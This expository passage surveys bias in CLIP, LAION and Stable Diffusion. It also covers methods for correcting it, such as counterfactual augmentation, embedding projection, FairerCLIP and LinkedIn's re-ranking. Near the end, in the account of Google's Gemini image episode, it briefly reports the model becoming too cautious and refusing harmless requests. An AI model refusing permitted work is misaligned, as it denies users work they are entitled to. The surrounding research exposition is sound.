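A linear model based on the LAION data predicted between 57% and 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's bias from word to word. The figure depended on which photographs the researchers used to represent women and men, and was highest for photographs from LAION itself. Results were similar for eleven other CLIP models and for two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, the data predicted 63% and 64% of the variation in how often they produced pictures of women.

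This is the most direct evidence in the field that such models absorb gender associations from captions. The summary figure of "60–70%" does not mean that balancing the captions would remove that share of the bias, because nobody retrained a model on altered data to test this. The rest of the web also contains similar patterns, so it is hard to separate cause from coincidence. When a person was mostly hidden, the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If it treated a nurse's uniform as a sign of a woman, it would have exaggerated the association between women and nursing in the data.

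The remaining 30% or 40% could come partly from indirect associations, for example if "ward" often appears in captions with "nurse". Training may also amplify some patterns, and the measurements contain errors. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. There is therefore good evidence that data explains most of a model's gender bias, but very little that it explains most of the bias in the racial labels that started the debate.

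In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from this larger dataset, using the version re-released in 2024 after a clean-up. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and the pictures yielded 79,902 usable faces. Two programs for estimating age, sex and race both showed that men, white people and adults aged 20 to 39 were over-represented, but their estimates differed. One put the share of males at 57% to 61%, and the other put it above 70%. Adding other languages to English made little difference to the overall make-up.

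Women in the sample tended to be younger than men, as they were in Google's image results. Men were also over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, the link between men and anger was 0.42 and the link between women and happiness was 0.19. The emotion-recognition program was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test, and it may rate the same expression as angrier on a man. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did not test whether models trained on LAION-5B had learned these associations.

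A test of image generators suggests that newer models can acquire new biases along with better data. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared the CLIP embeddings of 26,400 faces generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. In both versions, faces made from prompts such as "intelligent" or "trustworthy" generally lay closer to "attractive" faces, and faces made from the opposite words lay closer to "unattractive" ones. A separate face-recognition model gave similar results, so the pattern does not come only from CLIP's associations.

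When the prompt named no trait, the older version tended to produce faces closer to the "unattractive" ones for both sexes. In the newer version, women's faces had moved closer to the "attractive" ones, but men's had not. A user who asked the newer version only for a photo of a woman would therefore tend to get a face resembling the "attractive" ones.

Unlike CLIP, chat models that accept pictures can answer in their own words, and a developer can train them to refuse to guess from a face whether somebody is a criminal. The face-test percentages for CLIP and OpenCLIP, whose tested versions date from 2023 or earlier, are therefore weak evidence of how often a current assistant would insult someone. They remain relevant to software that still uses embeddings from such models to sort, search or filter pictures, where the user sees only the result and no refusal is possible.

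## Correcting training data, embeddings and rankings

Developers can make search engines and classifiers return less stereotyped results by changing the training data, the embeddings or the order of the results. Researchers call such a change debiasing when it is meant to weaken an unwanted association with a group.

### Adding, pairing and removing examples

The simplest change to training data is to add examples of people it under-represents. If a collection has 900 pictures of male engineers and 100 of female ones, a developer can collect 800 more pictures of women. Dixon and colleagues similarly added harmless passages to a toxicity classifier's training data.

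Collecting pictures of people can also cause harm. The New York Times reports that in 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones for users with dark skin by adding more people with dark skin to its data. The contractors it hired to collect face scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing", and may have exploited some of the people they scanned.

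Developers can also copy a training example and change only the group, for instance by editing a picture of a male mechanic to show a woman. Both versions keep the label "mechanic", so gender does not help the model predict the label within the pair. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) applied this method, called counterfactual data augmentation, to CLIP. Correcting only the network that processes pictures reduced the measured gender gap to zero in one test and to 0.08 in another. Correcting the whole model gave almost the same results, zero and 0.07, which suggests that most of the measured bias came from the picture network. A gap of zero on one gender test does not show that the model is free of other stereotypes.

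Developers can filter training data by deleting hateful captions, much as ImageNet's creators deleted offensive categories, or by deleting surplus pictures until men and women appear equally often with each label. Both methods leave the model with less data to learn from.

### Why balanced pictures did not stop amplification

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of balancing on two collections of pictures: COCO, which lists the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which names what someone is doing. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, but models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as they did for men.

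To measure such amplification, the researchers trained a second program to guess a person's gender from a picture's labels alone. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With COCO's correct labels, the program was right 67.7% of the time. They then gave it the classifier's outputs. For a fair comparison, they added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as those outputs. If the program guessed gender better from the classifier's outputs than from these degraded labels, the classifier had amplified the association.

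| Collection | Training pictures | Gender guessed from classifier's outputs | Gender guessed from equally accurate labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but did not reduce amplification. It also removed almost three quarters of the COCO classifier's training pictures, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false positives and misses, fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

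The measured amplification may be somewhat too high, because the guessing program received the classifier's raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, and raw scores contain more information. This does not affect the main finding, because the researchers used the same method before and after balancing.

Wang and colleagues think the models relied on cues that nobody had labelled. Suppose the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model learns to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so the researchers could not balance everything else in the pictures.

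Some of these cues remained after the researchers blacked out a box around every person in COCO. The program still guessed gender correctly from the classifier's outputs 64.0% of the time.

A different kind of training worked better. The researchers added a critic, a small network that tries to guess gender from the classifier's internal activity, and trained the classifier to make the critic fail:

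classifier's loss = error on the task − λ × critic's error

The number λ sets how much accuracy is traded for removing gender information from the classifier. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. The method can remove only the gender information that the critic learns to detect, and it needs training pictures with gender labels.

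A broader comparison suggests that many such methods achieve less than their inventors report. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, and used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time to find good settings for each. The tasks included recognising wavy hair and malignant skin growths. Most of the specialised methods did not clearly beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

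RandAugment, which alters training pictures at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, was the most reliable method, although it was not designed to reduce bias. On all seven collections, its results for both groups were at least as good as those of ordinary training. Tan and colleagues recommend it for improving fairness without losing accuracy, but in their results the gap between the groups narrowed on only two collections and widened slightly on the other five. Some other fairness measures improved more often.

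One method in the comparison retrains only the last layer of a network. It improved results for both groups on all seven collections when the researchers checked it on the data they had used to choose its settings, but on only two when they used separate test data.

### Subtracting a gender direction from word embeddings

Changing an embedding avoids collecting new data or retraining the original model. The best-known method comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied word embeddings trained on Google News, in which the difference between "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete analogies. The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title. Of 150 analogies generated from "she" and "he", 29 were judged to be stereotypes by at least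 half of the ten American raters.

Such embeddings can affect search rankings. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine two students' web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's page above Mary's for the query "computer science PhD student".

To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then calculated the single direction that best accounts for these differences, called g. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its embedding that lies along g:

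new embedding = (w − (w·g)g) ÷ length of (w − (w·g)g)

Here w is the word's original embedding and g has length 1. To calculate w·g, one multiplies each number in w by the number in the same position in g and adds the results. The division restores the embedding to length 1.

Suppose each word has only two numbers, with "she" at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.6, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives g = (1, 0). For "nurse", w·g is 0.6. Subtracting (0.6, 0) from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), and scaling that back to length 1 gives (0, 1).

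| Embedding of "nurse" | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Corrected (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The method makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but leaves words such as "queen" alone because gender is part of their meaning. A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to every neutral word. This can remove useful distinctions, since only "grandfather" is used in the expression "to grandfather a regulation".

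Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender association remains after this correction. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women. The correction moves all these words in a similar way, so they stay close together.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction g. That direction contributes only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, to their similarity. Removing it and rescaling the vectors to unit length gives a similarity of (0.5 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 0.45.

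Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender in the original embedding and used an algorithm to group their corrected versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and tested it on 4,000 others, and it correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of them. For a second method, which tries to confine gender to one number while the embedding is being trained, the classifier was correct 96.5% of the time.

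Not all of the remaining pattern is prejudice. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male-leaning included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Words about sport would form a cluster even in an embedding with no gender stereotypes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve such connections. But the remaining pattern is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the correction to prevent discrimination, because a program that ranks job applicants could still learn to favour men from words in their CVs other than "he" or "she".

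### Measuring and reducing skew in CLIP

CLIP's embeddings contain similar associations, which affect the pictures it returns for a written query. Researchers often measure the effect with MaxSkew, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) of LinkedIn defined in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. For each group, they calculate:

skew = ln(group's share of the top results ÷ its desired share)

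MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group. If men make up 70% of the top results and their desired share is 50%, their skew is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or 0.34, and women's is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or −0.51, so MaxSkew is 0.34. It is zero only when every group has exactly its desired share.

In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) used MaxSkew to test several corrections. They searched the face photographs in FairFace with ten prompts describing traits that cannot be judged from a face, such as "a photo of a criminal person" and "a photo of a friendly person", and examined the top 1,000 results. The table gives the figures for ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP.

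| Method | MaxSkew for sex | MaxSkew for race |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 0.206 | 0.768 |
| Simple projection | 0.349 | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.200 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.099 | 0.428 |

A race skew of 0.768 means the most over-represented group had about 2.2 times its desired share. FairerCLIP reduced this to about 1.5 times. Simple projection, which subtracts a biased direction from the text embeddings much as Bolukbasi's method does, reduced race skew but increased sex skew. On a smaller version of CLIP, it reduced sex skew but slightly increased race skew. A direction estimated from text may not match how pictures of different groups differ, which could explain these uneven results.

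FairerCLIP instead learns new versions of both the picture and text embeddings. It trains them to keep information about the intended label, stay aligned with each other, and reduce any statistical link with sex or race, including links more complicated than a single direction. It can also work without human labels by using CLIP's own predictions of people's sex and race, although any errors in those predictions carry over into the correction.

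Even a MaxSkew of zero would not make every result acceptable. A search for "a criminal person" that returns faces of all races in equal numbers still presents thousands of innocent people as criminals, so the sensible correction for a query like this is to return no results.

For ordinary queries, the right correction depends on its purpose. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) distinguish two goals in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*. Independence means that a picture's chance of selection does not depend on the group of the person it shows. Diversity means that all groups appear in roughly equal numbers. If 80% of a collection's pictures show men, a page of results with 80% men satisfies independence but not diversity.

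Ali and colleagues found that a simple method did well on both goals in image search. To return ten pictures of doctors, it searches separately for female and male doctors and takes the top five pictures from each search. The test collections were roughly balanced, which helped it meet both goals at once. The method leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it doesn't reduce bias in other uses of the model.

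Among methods that change the embeddings, they preferred fair PCA, which removes simple statistical links with a group while keeping as much other information as possible. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 63.8% after fair PCA corrected for gender. A rival method deletes the numbers in the embedding that are most informative about gender, and accuracy fell to about 40% when it deleted half of them. The comparison was not entirely independent, because Kleindessner had helped develop fair PCA.

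### Which gains hold on new data

A correction can work well on the kind of faces used to develop it and fail on other pictures. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by developing corrections with UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and trying them on FACET, a more varied collection made for fairness tests. The table shows MaxSkew for one version of CLIP.

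| Method | Gender, UTKFace | Gender, FACET | Age, UTKFace | Age, FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 0.114 | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.744 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 | 0.459 | 0.393 | 0.745 |
| Biased-prompts | 0.179 | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.635 |
| Joint V-L | 0.048 | 0.456 | 0.414 | 0.746 |
| New method | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.151 | 0.742 |

Joint V-L, an earlier method that corrects pictures and text together, removed more than half of the gender skew on UTKFace but almost none on FACET. The new method's strongest result is that its improvement for gender carried over to FACET, though its large improvement for age did not. Biased-prompts, which corrects only the text embeddings, made age skew worse on UTKFace but reduced it on FACET, so a useful correction can also go undetected in a test on familiar data.

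The new method corrects results only for queries that seem to need it. It finds the best match for a query and checks whether that match is about as close to descriptions of demographic groups as to the query. If so, the method adjusts the model to favour under-represented groups among the results, then resets it before the next query. Otherwise, it only tries to improve the match between text and picture.

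Han and colleagues report that this method also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 70.4%. Part of that gain may come from a larger version of CLIP, which the method uses to guide its adjustments to the smaller one. Adjusting a model for every query also takes extra computing, which could matter for a busy search engine.

In a recent independent comparison, Tan and colleagues measured how accurately CLIP detected wavy hair in photographs of celebrities. FairerCLIP barely changed the accuracy gap between men and women, reducing it from 16.0 to 15.6 points. SFID, another correction, reduced it to 13.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by two points. These findings are consistent with FairerCLIP's own results on skew, because a method can produce a more even mix of people without making CLIP equally accurate for each group.

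*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) tested the same two methods on FACET with an older version of CLIP. Both methods reduced the largest gender gap only from 48.9 to 47.2, while the F1 score fell from 59.2 to about 51. The researchers were proposing a competing method, so they had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of earlier ones, but their figures broadly agree with those from Tan and colleagues.

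Strengthening a correction past a certain point can increase bias and reduce accuracy. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) varied the strength of a correction to CLIP's text embeddings from 0 to 1. Its measure of bias on FairFace fell from 16.7 with no correction to 7.1 at a strength of 0.6, then rose to 13.2 at full strength. Accuracy on an easy set of ImageNet pictures was 99.1%, 98.5% and 87.8% at the same three strengths. Developers therefore have to tune the strength, and the best setting for one collection of images may be wrong for another.

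Giving every group a label equally often unavoidably reduces accuracy to some extent. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men in a collection wear glasses. A perfect classifier would label 60 women and 40 men. Labelling both groups equally often would require at least 20 mistakes, for example missing ten women and wrongly labelling ten men. But current models usually lose more accuracy than necessary. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) evaluated more than 1,000 existing models in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* and found that most were far from the best achievable combination of accuracy and fairness.

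### Re-ranking to a target mix

A search company can also reorder a model's results without changing the model. Geyik and colleagues developed a method for this at LinkedIn, where recruiters search for job candidates. The method takes a target share for each group and fills the list from the top. At each position, it calculates the minimum and maximum number of people from each group who should have appeared so far. If a group is below its minimum, the method adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

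Suppose the target is half women and half men. The best men score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90, and the best women score 0.88 and 0.85.

| Position | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.94 | Woman, 0.88 |
| 3 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.94 |
| 4 | Woman, 0.88 | Woman, 0.85 |

Checking every position matters because people look mostly at the top of a list. If the rule applied only to the page as a whole, a company could meet the target by putting all the women at the bottom. With four or more groups, this simple method can miss some of the minimums, so Geyik and colleagues also designed a slower one that always meets them all.

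LinkedIn tested the simple method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches with a representative gender mix rose from 33% to 95%. This increase was expected, because the method enforces the same rule that the measure checks. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many, which suggests that the new order did not make the results less useful. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiters.

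The algorithm accepts any target, so someone has to choose one. Geyik and colleagues say the target could come from the make-up of a population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. LinkedIn used the gender mix of the candidates who met each recruiter's search criteria. If women made up 30% of the qualified candidates, the target was 30% women. This prevents the ranking from adding to an imbalance but doesn't address why few women qualified.

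Choosing a target is harder for an image search engine, whose results could match the makeup of the workforce, an equal split or the pictures available on the web. The engine also rarely has data on the gender or race of the people pictured, so it would have to guess from their appearance. Re-ranking can't add pictures either, so if a search for a trade finds only three usable pictures of women, they can't fill half of a long page.

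### When the target contradicts the query

A target mix of demographic groups makes sense only if the query does not determine which group should appear. A user who searches for "doctor" may be happy to see men and women of many races, but one who searches for "female doctor" has asked for women. Some queries determine the group without naming it. For instance, all the signers of the US Declaration of Independence were white men, so a more diverse page of portraits would be inaccurate.

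In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator mistakenly produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. It also showed people of colour as America's founders. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users around the world might reasonably want that range when they ask for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for requests where it was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish enough technical detail for outsiders to reconstruct exactly what went wrong.

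The correction addressed a real problem, since image generators often show mostly white men for many jobs. But it caused new offence by putting Nazi uniforms on people whom the Nazis persecuted or regarded as inferior. The same behaviour would have passed a test that used only prompts such as "doctor" and "engineer".

Searching separately for male and female doctors would fail in the same way if a company applied the method to every query. Selective correction is safer, but the check that Han and colleagues use might not catch the problem, because it measures how closely a match resembles demographic descriptions, not whether history determines the answer. LinkedIn's rule protects against this because its target comes from the people who match the search. If they are all men, the target is 100% men. An image generator has no list of real people to draw on, so its developers have to teach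 it which requests leave the demographics of the people depicted open.
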